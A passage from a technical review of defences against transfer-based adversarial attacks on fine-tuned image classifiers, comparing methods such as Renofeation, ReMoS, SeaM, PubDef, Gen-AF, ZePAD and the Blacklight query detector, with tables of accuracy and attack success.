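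*Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) addresses this more directly with a related defence. It considers companies that keep a full model private but publish a compact version for phones, which an attacker can use as a surrogate. The defence, similarity unpairing, trains the models to have less similar gradients with respect to the input. This reduced vulnerability while preserving the compact model's accuracy. A robust form of distillation, which trains one network to reproduce another's outputs or features, gave similar protection but lowered accuracy by 10% to 15%. A developer who fine-tunes a public model could try the same objective as similarity unpairing, since anyone with the source model can compute its gradients.

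### Starting again from random weights

*Renofeation* (short for "re-training with noisy feature distillation"), by Chin and colleagues, goes further by discarding the source model's weights. The researchers first checked whether fine-tuning every layer already makes a model different enough to resist attack. They used Rezaei and Liu's attack, which makes one feature of the public encoder very large, but changed each pixel value by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack fooled fully fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks on 14% to 89% of the images they had originally classified correctly, depending on the dataset. The rate was highest for dog breeds, all of which are in ImageNet, so the network probably had to change very little.

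Chin and colleagues also measured how far each model was from its source, using both weights and features. Across five training methods and five datasets, the attack tended to succeed less often on models that were further away. Networks trained from random weights resisted it best, and Renofeation tries to make up for their lower accuracy by training such a network with

loss = classification loss + λ · Σ over layers l of ‖f_l(x) − f_l⁰(x)‖₂²

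where f_l and f_l⁰ are the features at layer l in the new network and the source model. The second term lets the network learn the source model's features without inheriting its weights.

The "noisy" part comes from two techniques that stop the network from copying those features too exactly. Spatial dropout randomly switches off 10% of the feature maps during training. Stochastic weight averaging saves the weights every 500 iterations in the last phase of training and uses the average of the saved weights as the final model.

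The table gives results for ResNet-18. In each cell, the first number is clean accuracy and the second is the attack success rate on images the model had classified correctly.

| Dataset | Fine-tuned, every layer | Trained from scratch | Renofeation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 81.84% / 89.36% | 70.77% / 5.99% | 78.11% / 9.83% |
| Birds | 77.67% / 50.33% | 69.76% / 6.14% | 79.03% / 3.41% |
| Human actions | 77.19% / 73.75% | 51.90% / 5.82% | 79.07% / 7.16% |
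| Indoor scenes | 75.37% / 54.75% | 59.93% / 6.73% | 76.79% / 11.08% |
| Flowers | 95.71% / 14.07% | 87.38% / 3.00% | 95.59% / 2.86% |
| Average | 81.56% / 56.45% | 67.95% / 5.54% | 81.72% / 6.87% |

Renofeation was about as accurate as fine-tuning and nearly as resistant to the attack as training from scratch. If we assume that images the model already got wrong stay wrong under attack, robust accuracy on the whole indoor-scenes test set is 34% for fine-tuning, 56% for training from scratch and 68% for Renofeation.

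The baseline in an ablation was DELTA, an existing method that uses the same feature penalty but starts from the pre-trained weights. It averaged 83.02% clean accuracy, and the attack succeeded 74.27% of the time. Starting from random weights instead reduced the success rate to about 32%, but also lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Adding dropout and weight averaging reduced the success rate to 6.87% with almost no further loss of accuracy. Results were similar for ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones.

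This is good evidence that Renofeation resists one attack, but that attack seems rather weak. It had a perturbation budget of 0.4, about 13 times the usual 8/255, yet fooled networks trained from scratch only 3% to 7% of the time. In the 2026 benchmark, iterated FGSM transferred much better between separately trained convolutional networks, with a far smaller budget. The tasks differ, but an attack designed to transfer between unrelated networks might do much better against Renofeation. A network that learns the source model's features by distillation could also share its weaknesses without sharing its weights. Bortsova and colleagues' ImageNet networks seemed to share weaknesses even though their architectures differed.

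An adaptive attacker could distil several networks from the public model, each starting from different random weights, and search for a perturbation that works on all of them. The feature penalty needs no labels, so any suitable collection of images would do. Chin and colleagues did not test this attack. Renofeation is also not meant to withstand white-box attacks, since it never trains on adversarial examples.

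### Removing weights that the new task does not need

Training from random weights loses much of the convenience of fine-tuning. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReMoS*, a different group from the one led by Zhang and Song, keep most of the source model's weights and reset the rest. The name stands for "relevant model slicing", after a technique in software engineering that keeps only the lines of a program that matter for a particular use. ReMoS has four steps:

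1. Run the downstream training images through the source model and count how many of them activate each neuron above a threshold.
2. Give each weight the sum of the counts for the two neurons it connects.
3. Rank the weights by this sum and by their absolute size, both from lowest to highest, and subtract the second rank from the first.
4. Keep the weights with the highest scores, set the others to zero, and fine-tune as usual.

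Suppose a model has 1,000 weights. A weight that ranks 900th for use and 200th for size scores 700 and is kept, while one that ranks 300th for use and 950th for size scores −650 and is dropped. Large weights matter a lot to the source model, so a large weight that the new task rarely uses may carry over a weakness without helping much. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe this as a heuristic and did not identify which weights cause which weaknesses.

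ReMoS was tested on the same five datasets as Renofeation. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it reduced the success of Rezaei and Liu's kind of attack by 75% on ResNet-18 and 78% on ResNet-50, while lowering accuracy by less than 2%. Choosing the weights took a few minutes, and the network then learned about as quickly as in ordinary fine-tuning.

The ReMoS paper criticises Renofeation for losing accuracy, especially on ResNet-50, but the comparison is unfair. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained every model for 30,000 iterations, whereas Chin and colleagues had used 90,000 for networks that start from random weights. With the longer training, Renofeation was more accurate on ResNet-50 than on ResNet-18 for all five datasets. The ReMoS experiments therefore show that Renofeation needs more training, which is a disadvantage, but not that it is inherently less accurate.

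Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering*, repeated the ReMoS experiments and compared the method with their own, SeaM. SeaM learns which weights to remove by minimising

classification loss + α · (share of weights kept)

SeaM gives each weight an adjustable relevance score and keeps only the weights that score above zero. The developer then fine-tunes the resulting network. In the table, the first number is again clean accuracy and the second is attack success, averaged over the five datasets.

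| Network | Fine-tuned | ReMoS | SeaM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80% / 79% | 74% / 40% | 79% / 19% |
| ResNet-50 | 85% / 66% | 82% / 19% | 84% / 14% |

The attack's 40% success rate against ReMoS on ResNet-18 is much higher than the 15% reported in the original ReMoS paper. Qi and colleagues attribute the difference to extra dropout layers that the ReMoS researchers added during fine-tuning. With those layers, the attack succeeded 44% of the time on ordinary fine-tuned models, 20% on ReMoS and 12% on SeaM. Dropout alone (44%) therefore gave nearly as much protection as ReMoS without dropout (40%).

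ReMoS also removed far fewer weights than its description suggests, only 10% in ResNet-18 and 3% in ResNet-50, while SeaM removed about half. Removing so few weights may be effective partly because of which layers they come from. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that ReMoS removes more large weights from the later layers, and the attack in these tests targets the features just before the last layer. ReMoS reduced the success of attacks that also target earlier layers by 63%, compared with 75% for the original attack on the same network. PAP, which targets an encoder's early layers, would be a useful test.

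### Vision transformers and adaptive attacks

The image experiments in all four papers use convolutional networks, so they provide little evidence about the vision transformers that many developers now fine-tune. These models also need protection, as *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) reports an average success rate above 90% against fine-tuned versions, across three fine-tuning schemes and ten datasets. The attack finds the most vulnerable layers of the public model and changes their features, so it would be a good test of whether a defence has made the fine-tuned model different enough from its source.

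The closest evidence comes from transformer language models. Zhang, Li and colleagues applied ReMoS to two of them, BERT and RoBERTa, and attacked them by swapping words. The attacks' average success rate fell from 80% to 48%, with a 1% loss of accuracy. This is a smaller reduction than on images, although the attacker in these tests also knew the downstream dataset.

ReMoS and SeaM should be easier to extend to vision transformers than Renofeation, because they remove individual weights, which every neural network has. Qi and colleagues expected SeaM to work on transformers for this reason but had not tested it. Renofeation uses spatial dropout, which is designed for convolutional layers, so a transformer version would need a substitute.

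None of the four papers includes an adaptive attack. Against ReMoS, an attacker could collect public images similar to the downstream data, run the published code on their own copy of the source model, and craft adversarial examples on the resulting model. If the attacker's images activate roughly the same neurons as the developer's, the two models will lose roughly the same weights, and the attacker will again have a close surrogate. The same approach could work against SeaM. Researchers could test it easily, since the code and source models are public.

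### The cost of being different

Developers fine-tune a public model because its features are useful, so moving away from those features can reduce accuracy. In *To Transfer or Not to Transfer* (2020), fine-tuning a BERT fake-news detector at a higher learning rate changed its outputs and made an attack based on the public model harder, but reduced accuracy from 92% to 70%. The paper's other attack targets words that are important to the fine-tuned classifier's predictions, and retraining the public word vectors does not stop it.

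The problem is worse when data are scarce. Chin and colleagues repeated their ResNet-18 experiments with a third of the training images, which left about seven per class for flowers. Average accuracy fell from 68% to 39% for networks trained from scratch, from 83% to 75% for DELTA, and from 82% to 73% for Renofeation. The gap between Renofeation and DELTA roughly doubled, from 1.3 to 2.7 points. Renofeation was still much more accurate than training from scratch, and the attack succeeded against it no more than 16% of the time on any dataset.

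Renofeation lost the most accuracy relative to DELTA on dogs, where the source model was already most useful. When trained on all the data, it was 6 points less accurate than DELTA on ResNet-18 and 8 points less accurate on ResNet-101. The attack was also most successful on dogs, fooling the DELTA version of ResNet-18 on 95.65% of the images it had classified correctly. Developers whose task is very similar to the source task may therefore have the most reason to move away from the source model, but they may also lose the most accuracy if they do.

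Still, Renofeation shows that some of this conflict is avoidable. A network needs useful features for ordinary images to be accurate, but an attacker can exploit its resemblance to the source model only if the two networks react similarly to altered images. The feature penalty applies only to the training images, so a network can match its source on ordinary images and differ on altered ones. Shafahi and colleagues' penalty is limited in the same way. As a result, a network fine-tuned from a robust source model may lose robustness on altered images, while one fine-tuned from a fragile model may avoid its source's weaknesses.

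*Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) makes a similar distinction but uses it differently. It also attributes the success of these attacks to how little an encoder's weights change during fine-tuning. Yet its defence preserves the encoder's features for clean images and trains the encoder at a lower learning rate than the new layer. The defence uses adversarial training to bring the features of altered images closer to those of the originals.

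## Training against the attacks a public model makes possible

A developer who fine-tunes a public model knows what an attacker can download, so they can prepare for the adversarial examples an attacker is likely to make with it. They can train on such examples, or combine several models so that an example made on one must also fool the others. These defences are narrower than ordinary adversarial training, which prepares a network for attackers who have its own weights, but they usually reduce clean accuracy less.

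### Models that vote

In 2018, Wang and colleagues proposed a defence that fine-tunes several models from different public sources and has them vote on each image. Suppose images crafted on one model's source fool that model 90% of the time and each of two other models 10% of the time. If these outcomes are independent, an image will fool a majority of the three models only about 17% of the time.

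However, the errors may not be independent, because networks pre-trained on the same data, such as those of Bortsova and colleagues, can share weaknesses. An attacker who knows all the sources can also search for a single image that fools them all.

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Misclassification Attacks in Transfer Learning*, tested a different kind of ensemble. All its networks come from the same source model, but each distinguishes only two classes. A task with K classes needs K(K − 1)/2 networks, so five classes need ten. To build the network for one pair of classes, the developer takes these steps:

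1. Run images of the two classes through the source model and record how strongly each part of it responds.
2. Remove the least active filters from the convolutional layers and the least active connections from the fully connected ones.
3. Fine-tune what is left on the two classes.
4. Repeat the pruning and fine-tuning several times, but only on the layers that are not frozen.

A network that only distinguishes two people needs few of the source model's features, and an attacker cannot exploit features the network no longer has. ReMoS and SeaM use a similar idea to prune a single network for the whole task.

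The ensemble accepts a label only if all K − 1 networks that deal with that class vote for it. Otherwise it rejects the image. Two classes can never both get all their votes, because one network chooses between them.

This rule gives less protection than it might seem to. Suppose someone disguises a photograph of person 1 as person 2 in a five-person system. The networks that compare person 2 with persons 3, 4 and 5 were not trained on images of person 1, and may well vote for person 2 because the image imitates that person's features. The result then depends on the one network that compares persons 1 and 2, and if it misclassifies the image, person 2 can get all four votes.

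In the experiments, that network usually resisted the attacks. Wu and colleagues used two small tasks, one with five faces (647 training images) and one with five traffic signs (214 images), and ran the feature-matching attack of Wang and colleagues. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on faces and 97% on signs. With the ensemble, targeted attacks succeeded 1% of the time on faces and 2% on signs, and untargeted attacks 4% and 10%. In a direct comparison, untargeted attacks succeeded 79% of the time against the neuron-distance defence and 4% against the ensemble. Clean accuracy was 99% without a defence, 95% with the neuron-distance defence and 98% with the ensemble.

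A rejected image counts as a failed attack here. That is reasonable for a face lock, but someone attacking a car may only need it to miss a stop sign. Wu and colleagues report that rejections were rare.

The bigger problem is scale. The face task that Wang and colleagues used had 65 people, so it would require 2,080 networks, and 64 of them would have to agree on every image. If each of those 64 is right on 99% of clean images and their errors are independent, all 64 are right on only 53%. Training would also take much longer. Wu and colleagues report that one of their networks takes less than ten minutes to train and the neuron-distance defence takes two hours, but that defence protects a whole model. Ten networks could take up to 100 minutes, and 2,080 could take up to two weeks on one graphics card.

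Each network also needs its own pruning settings. When five networks used the same settings, their accuracy ranged from 50% to 97% and the attack's success rate from 0% to 80%. Fewer networks would be needed if each covered three pairs of classes, but targeted attacks then succeeded 15% of the time and untargeted ones 27%.

### Training on examples from other people's models

A developer can also train a single network on adversarial examples made with public models. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) considered an attacker who downloads a model trained for the same task as the victim, crafts adversarial examples on it and submits them to the victim. This attacker can use any public model and any known attack, but cannot train or fine-tune a network or send the victim many queries.

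With s surrogates and a attack methods, there are s · a ways to make an adversarial example xᵢ from an image x. PubDef trains the network f to minimise

L(f(x), y) + Σ πᵢ · L(f(xᵢ), y), summed over the s · a combinations

where πᵢ is the weight given to combination i. The simplest version picks one combination at random at each training step, and it worked about as well as the alternatives on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, giving more weight to the combinations that currently caused the highest loss raised accuracy under attack from 58.6% to 63.0%.

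The loss resembles that of ordinary adversarial training, but the altered images depend only on the surrogates, not on the network being trained, so the developer can make them once, before training starts. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that 50 epochs of PubDef take as much computing time as 26 epochs of ordinary adversarial training, including the time spent making the images.

Training one network against several surrogates also worked much better than keeping a separate network for each. In a test with four surrogates, a defender who chose at random among four specialised networks, using the best possible odds for each, could expect 73.0% accuracy. A single network trained against all four surrogates scored at least 90.4% against each.

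### Which surrogates to train on

The way a surrogate had been trained mattered more than its architecture. Sitawarin and colleagues sorted public models into four groups: ordinary ones, ones adversarially trained with L∞ budgets, ones adversarially trained with L2 budgets, and ones trained to cope with corruptions such as blur. For CIFAR-10 they used one surrogate from each group and made the training examples with PGD alone. Leaving out a group had very uneven effects:

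| Surrogates used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the best transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| One from each group | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| No ordinary model | 95.4% | 83.4% |
| No L∞ model | 95.3% | 80.6% |
| No L2 model | 95.0% | 60.1% |
| No corruption model | 94.9% | 56.9% |

Using all 24 surrogates instead of four raised accuracy under attack by only about 1 point and lowered clean accuracy by about as much.

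The main tests combined 24 public models with 11 attack methods, which gives 264 attacks. The table shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under the attack that lowered it most. The adversarially trained networks are the most robust on RobustBench with the same architecture.

| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% / 0.0% | 85.3% / 68.8% | 96.1% / 88.6% |
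| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% / 0.0% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 76.2% / 50.8% |
| ImageNet | 80.4% / 0.0% | 63.0% / 36.2% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

PubDef beats adversarial training on both measures, probably because it only has to protect the points where transferred examples tend to land, whereas adversarial training has to protect every point within the budget.

Sitawarin and colleagues also tried making a model differ from the public ones. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with a penalty on large gradients and on gradients that pointed the same way as those of the public models. It reached 86.1% accuracy on clean images and 49.9% under the best attack, both far below PubDef. Other penalties might do better, but if a developer knows which adversarial examples to expect, training on them seems more effective than making the model different in general.

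### Surrogates that the developer did not expect

PubDef also held up well against attacks it had not trained on. Accuracy under the strongest of all 264 attacks was 1.7 points lower on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet than under the few attacks used in training. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that transferred examples occupy a small region around each image, so a few of them can represent the rest. They found some evidence for this in surrogates adversarially trained with L∞ budgets, whose perturbations had an average cosine similarity of 0.23. The average was only 0.04 for ordinary surrogates, which makes the explanation less convincing for them.

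The "unseen" surrogates were not entirely unseen either, because the researchers used them to check their choice of training surrogates. After choosing one surrogate per group, they tested the network against all the public models and swapped in a different surrogate if attacks made on it worked better. They made one such swap for CIFAR-100 and one for ImageNet. They made none for CIFAR-10, where picking a surrogate at random from each group gave 77.3% accuracy under attack instead of 88.6%. Ignoring the groups gave 62.9%, less than adversarial training gave.

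The results with one group left out of training are a better guide to what happens when an attacker uses an unfamiliar kind of surrogate. A network trained against three of the groups lost up to 32 points under attacks from the fourth.

The tests never use a victim's own source model as the surrogate, which matters for fine-tuned models. The attacker in those tests also has a public model for the same task, which usually does not exist when the downstream classes are private. A developer could adapt the method by making adversarial examples both on their source model, using the backbone attack, which needs no labels, and on a few copies of that model fine-tuned in different ways. With only a few thousand training images, this would take little compute.

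### Preparing a public encoder for attack

Gen-AF, the defence in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, comes close to this. It is designed to stop attacks such as AdvEncoder and PAP, which need only the public encoder. The researchers first tried simpler defences on a traffic-sign task. Adversarially training only the classification layer still let attacks succeed more than half the time on average, and distilling the encoder into a new network gave a similar result. Pruning began to weaken the attacks slightly once it had removed 60% of the weights, but by then clean accuracy had fallen by nearly 30%.

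Gen-AF therefore retrains the encoder in two stages. The first trains on adversarial examples, at a low learning rate for the encoder, with a penalty that keeps images in the same position relative to one another. For each image, the method turns its distances from the other images into shares, with closer images getting larger shares. If Cᵢⱼ is image j's share for image i when both are clean, and Aᵢⱼ is its share when both are altered, the penalty is

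Σ [ Cᵢⱼ · ln(Cᵢⱼ / Aᵢⱼ) + (1 − Cᵢⱼ) · ln((1 − Cᵢⱼ) / (1 − Aᵢⱼ)) ]

If a share is 0.6 for both the clean and the altered images, it adds nothing to the penalty. If the attack reduces it from 0.6 to 0.3, it adds about 0.19. The penalty thus allows features to move as long as similar images stay together.

In the second stage, the developer tries to recover clean accuracy. For each layer, the developer measures how much a limited change to that layer's weights alone can raise the loss on adversarial examples. If changing one layer can raise the loss from 1.0 to 1.8, but changing another can raise it only to 1.1, robustness depends much more on the first layer. The developer then freezes the sensitive layers and trains the least sensitive ones on clean images.

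In the paper's algorithm listing, Gen-AF generates its adversarial examples once, before the first stage, by running PGD on the initial model. If the experiments followed this listing, Gen-AF is closer to PubDef than to ordinary adversarial training, because it prepares the network for examples made on the public encoder rather than on the network's own final weights.

Robust accuracy varies widely with the pre-training method and the attack. Across encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10 with different methods, average robust accuracy over six tasks ranged from 65% to 87% under AdvEncoder. On a task with 20 ImageNet classes, one encoder kept 72.12% accuracy under AdvEncoder but only 14.20% under PAP.

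Some of the improvement probably has little to do with robustness. With an encoder pre-trained by BYOL, an ordinary fine-tuned model classified 83.22% of clean animal photographs correctly, while a model fine-tuned with Gen-AF classified 91.48% of altered ones correctly. Undoing the effect of an attack would only bring accuracy back to about 83%, so either Gen-AF's training also makes the model more accurate, or the two figures come from different set-ups.

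*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* reports that Gen-AF raised robust accuracy from 35.58% to 62.28% but cut clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. The clean-accuracy comparison seems to mix two encoders. The 81.99% matches an undefended encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10, while the 68.69% belongs to one pre-trained on ImageNet. The Gen-AF paper reports a clean accuracy of 62.81% for the undefended ImageNet encoder on the same task, so Gen-AF may not have reduced clean accuracy.

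### ZePAD

ZePAD, the defence that the zero-sacrifice paper proposes, combines three encoders. Two are public encoders pre-trained with different methods, which the developer tunes on adversarial examples with a loss much like Gen-AF's. The developer trains the third from scratch on clean local images, using SimCLR, a method that learns features without labels. Each encoder has its own classifier, and ZePAD adds up their predicted probabilities with weights that depend on confidence. If the highest probability in encoder i's prediction is mᵢ, its weight is proportional to

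cᵢ = mᵢ · e^(3(mᵢ − 0.5))

For example, encoders with top probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 get 55%, 36% and 9% of the total weight. The reasoning is that a network tends to be more confident about images like those it was trained on, so the local encoder should count for more on clean images and the other two on altered ones.

The experiments used ResNet-18 encoders. The attacker ran AdvEncoder on one of the two public encoders with a budget of 10/255 and did not know about the other. The first four columns of figures below are averages over 11 pre-training methods, all applied to CIFAR-10. The last column, calculated from the Gen-AF paper, is the average clean accuracy of undefended models for ten of those methods.

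| Task | Undefended: clean | Undefended: robust | ZePAD: clean | ZePAD: robust | Undefended in the Gen-AF paper: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.34% | 22.41% | 93.57% | 78.27% | 93.05% |
| STL10 | 82.63% | 52.03% | 82.51% | 73.13% | 82.43% |
| Animals10 | 88.52% | 54.22% | 98.14% | 88.46% | 79.97% |
| Traffic signs | 79.18% | 17.22% | 94.51% | 74.93% | 94.86% |
| 20 ImageNet classes | 63.09% | 33.15% | 73.41% | 62.48% | 57.26% |
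| House numbers (SVHN) | 66.41% | 13.11% | 94.59% | 86.97% | 93.05% |

ZePAD's largest average gain in robust accuracy was on SVHN, from 13.11% to 86.97%. It also kept some protection when the developer tuned the public encoders only once, on CIFAR-10, and reused them for other tasks. Compared with tuning on each task's own data, robust accuracy was about the same on STL10, at 73.19%, but fell from 74.93% to 55.00% on traffic signs and from 86.97% to 59.47% on SVHN.

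### Is the defence really free?

Calling ZePAD "zero-sacrifice" is nearly right if it means that clean accuracy rarely falls by much. Average clean accuracy fell slightly on STL10, and one encoder lost almost 4 points on CIFAR-10. But the claim that ZePAD improves clean accuracy depends heavily on the baseline.

On SVHN, ZePAD scored 28 points higher than its baseline, but the undefended models in the Gen-AF paper were within 2 points of ZePAD. On traffic signs, the Gen-AF paper's undefended models were slightly ahead, probably because their encoders had been updated, while ZePAD's baseline seems to have used a frozen one. Features learned from photographs of animals and vehicles are little help with house numbers, so almost any training on the new images would improve accuracy. On the animal photographs and the 20 ImageNet classes, ZePAD is well ahead of both sets of undefended models, although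 differences in set-up could explain part of the gap.

ZePAD's clean accuracy on SVHN also hardly depended on the public encoder. It stayed between 93.9% and 95.4% for all 11 pre-training methods, while the baseline ranged from 57.9% to 73.3%. That suggests most of the accuracy came from training on SVHN's house numbers.

An ablation on Animals10 separates some of these effects. The public encoder under attack was pre-trained with DINO, and the adversarial tuning used CIFAR-10 images.

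| Version | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One undefended encoder | 85.01% | 35.46% |
| Three encoders, no adversarial tuning | 90.84% | 59.40% |
| Two tuned encoders, no local one | 84.51% | 72.47% |
| Full ZePAD | 91.66% | 74.71% |

Without the local encoder, clean accuracy is slightly lower than with no defence at all, so the clean gain depends on that encoder. Combining three encoders without any adversarial tuning gives about 60% of the total gain in robustness. The attack was made for one of the three, and the other two can outvote that one, much as in the ensemble that Wang and colleagues proposed. The weighting formula adds little. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, plain averaging gave 75.84% robust accuracy and the formula gave 77.74%.

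A fairer baseline would have several encoders, as ZePAD does. In one test in the ZePAD paper, the undefended model appears to combine two public encoders, since it is often more accurate than either alone. Compared with that model, ZePAD lost clean accuracy on three of the six tasks, by an average of 1.94 points on CIFAR-10 and less than 1 point on the other two, but gained 21 points on SVHN.

The extra computation at prediction time is modest. Processing a batch of 256 images took about 32% longer than with one encoder, and memory use rose from 67 to 157 megabytes. Training the local encoder may be a greater obstacle, because many developers who fine-tune have too few images to train a good one from scratch.

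The ZePAD paper also compares ZePAD with other defences on STL10, using an encoder pre-trained on ImageNet. ZePAD scored 82.07% on clean images and 73.26% under the AdvEncoder attack, compared with 68.69% and 62.28% for Gen-AF. Ordinary adversarial training scored 22.19% on clean images, which suggests that it had barely learned the task. It would have been a stronger baseline with a training schedule like that of Ngnawé and colleagues.

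### Attackers who know about the defence

These defences have faced few adaptive attacks. Wu and colleagues discuss such attacks but did not test any. They argue that the pruned networks depend on private training data, so knowing the method is not enough to reproduce them. But they concede that someone with similar data could build close surrogates, and suggest adding randomness to the pruning. Anyone could collect similar data for their face task, which uses photographs of public figures.

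Sitawarin and colleagues tested their defence, PubDef, more thoroughly and reported its limits. White-box PGD reduces its accuracy to 0%. The Square query attack, with 1,000 queries, reduces it to 8.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 67.3% for adversarial training. The researchers expect developers to keep the weights secret and to use a separate defence against query attacks. Combining PubDef with random noise, for instance, raised accuracy under the Square attack to 79.8%, about the same as adversarial training with noise. Attacks crafted on four public models at once were weaker than the best attack from a single model.

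They did not test an attacker who trains a new surrogate, because they assumed the attacker could not train one. That assumption is weak for fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning takes as few resources for an attacker as for a developer.

The ZePAD paper's "white-box" test is misleadingly named, because the attacker knows which two public encoders the developer used and can download the originals, but does not have the tuned weights, the local encoder or the classifiers. Average robust accuracy in this test was 89.10% on SVHN and 52.35% on the 20 ImageNet classes, though one pair of encoders reached only 30.75% on the ImageNet task. The paper argues that real attackers would struggle to learn even which encoders a developer had chosen. However, Chen and colleagues' label-only test could identify single frozen encoders, though a vote among three tuned ones would probably be harder to trace.

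A larger perturbation budget also weakens the defence. On CIFAR-10, raising the budget from 10/255 to 16/255, with no other change to the attack, cut robust accuracy averaged over five encoders from 79.46% to 57.75%.

ZePAD's tests don't include an attack on the three encoders and the weighting formula together, and the formula gives an attacker something new to exploit. Suppose an image makes one encoder assign a probability of 99% to a wrong label, while the other two assign 60% to the correct label and spread the rest over many classes. Plain averaging would give the correct label 40% and the wrong label 33%. ZePAD gives the confident encoder 73% of the weight, so the wrong label gets about 72% and the correct label about 16%. The local encoder is an obvious target because it was never trained on adversarial examples. The attacker does not have its weights, but could train a similar encoder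 with SimCLR on similar images.

Testing this should be fairly easy, because the code is public and PGD can follow the gradient through both the formula and the encoders. Researchers could first give the attacker all the real weights, then only substitutes trained on other data. Accuracy near 0% in the first test would mean that ZePAD, like PubDef, fails against an attacker who has its weights but is still useful as long as they stay secret. Low accuracy in the second test would be much more serious, because an attacker would need only public models and their own images.

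## Defences applied at prediction time

All the defences described so far change the model's weights or train new networks to run alongside it. A developer whose model is already in use may prefer to keep the weights and change only how the system handles each incoming image. Most defences of this kind need little computation, but they do little against adversarial examples that an attacker prepared entirely on the source model. Randomised smoothing has a mathematical guarantee against any attacker, but only for very small changes to the image.

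### Dropping random pixels

An adversarial example relies on a precise pattern of small changes, so random damage to the image may stop it from working. In 2018 Wang and colleagues tested this by deleting random pixels before classification. They classified each image three times, deleting a different random set of pixels each time, and took the majority label. If all three labels differed, they picked one at random. Further repetitions brought little improvement.

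On the face model, deleting about 40% of the pixels reduced the success rate of targeted attacks from 92.6% to 30.3%, but clean accuracy fell from 98.55% to 91.4%. The same group's neuron-distance defence reduced the success of targeted attacks by about as much and kept clean accuracy at 95.69%. Deleting pixels was less effective against untargeted attacks, which still succeeded 92.47% of the time, probably because random deletions rarely move an image's features back to where they were before the attack.

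Results on traffic signs were similar, but the defence failed on the iris model, which is very sensitive to noise. Deleting only 2% of the pixels made the model's accuracy collapse, yet targeted attacks still succeeded 55.5% of the time and untargeted attacks always succeeded.

These tests used adversarial examples made without the defence in mind. Wang and colleagues concede that an attacker can get around it by deleting random pixels while crafting the image. In the notation of their feature-matching attack, the attacker would solve

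minimise over x′: the average over random masks m of ‖T_K(m ∘ x′) − T_K(x_t)‖₂

where a mask m is 0 for deleted pixels and 1 for the others. The attacker cannot predict which masks the developer's system will draw, but only needs to know roughly how it draws them. Trying new masks at every step removes changes that work only when particular pixels survive, and leaves changes that work with most masks.

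The majority vote can then help the attacker. Suppose each of the three predictions is the attacker's label with probability p and the correct label otherwise. The attacker's label wins the vote with probability 3p² − 2p³. Voting lowers the attacker's chance from 30% to about 22%, but if the attacker has raised p to 80%, voting increases it to about 90%.

### Detecting repeated queries

An attacker who refines an image through queries has to submit many versions of it, which ordinary users rarely do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed storing recent queries and looking for new ones that are too similar to them. That system examined each account separately, so an attacker could open another account whenever the system banned one. In one example, an attacker who did this got answers to 322 of 328 queries.

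Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, proposed a detector that compares queries from all accounts at once. It would take too long to compare every new image with millions of old ones pixel by pixel, so Blacklight reduces each image to a short fingerprint:

1. It adds a secret random offset to each pixel value and rounds the result down to a multiple of 50, on the 0–255 scale. Most tiny changes disappear at this stage.
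2. It lays the values out in one long row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and so 3,053 overlapping runs.
3. It puts each run through a one-way hash function, which turns it into a number that nobody can feasibly convert back. Identical runs get the same number, and runs that differ at all get unrelated ones.
4. It sorts the numbers and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint.

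Blacklight rejects a query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 numbers with any stored fingerprint. Changing a single pixel value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so the fingerprint stays almost the same. The secret offset and the hashing make it hard for an attacker to work out which small changes would alter the fingerprint.

Li (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Networks in the Wild*, tested the Blacklight defence against eight query attacks on four image classifiers. Blacklight detected every attack, after an average of two to eight queries for seven of them and 18 to 42 for the slowest. When it rejected the queries it detected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Without Blacklight, five of the attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time on ImageNet, taking about 9,000 to 12,000 queries on average.

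Blacklight adds little overhead. A million fingerprints take up about 2 gigabytes, and checking a CIFAR-10 image took 4 to 8 milliseconds, compared with 50 to classify it. Blacklight wrongly rejected 0.37% of a million ImageNet photographs and 1.74% of frames from videos of faces, where neighbouring frames look alike. The video test left out exact duplicates, which Blacklight would also flag. A service could respond to duplicates by resending its stored answer, which gives an attacker no new information.

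Attackers who are allowed to change the image more are harder to detect, because their queries can differ more from one another. When Li tripled the perturbation budget on CIFAR-10, Blacklight detected only 55% of attacks by HSJA, one of the faster methods. Lowering the threshold from 25 shared numbers to 15 increased detection to 80%, but it also increased false alarms from roughly zero to 0.74%, or 7,400 wrongly rejected images a day for a service that receives a million. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, show that this trade-off between detection and false alarms is inherent in such detectors, and derive upper limits on how many attacks they can catch.

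Li also tested attackers who knew about Blacklight. Blacklight clears its database regularly, so an attacker could stop after each rejection and continue after the next reset. With daily resets, the fastest successful attack would have taken about three years. However, *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reports that later adaptive attacks have defeated detectors of this kind.

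### Attacks that need no second query

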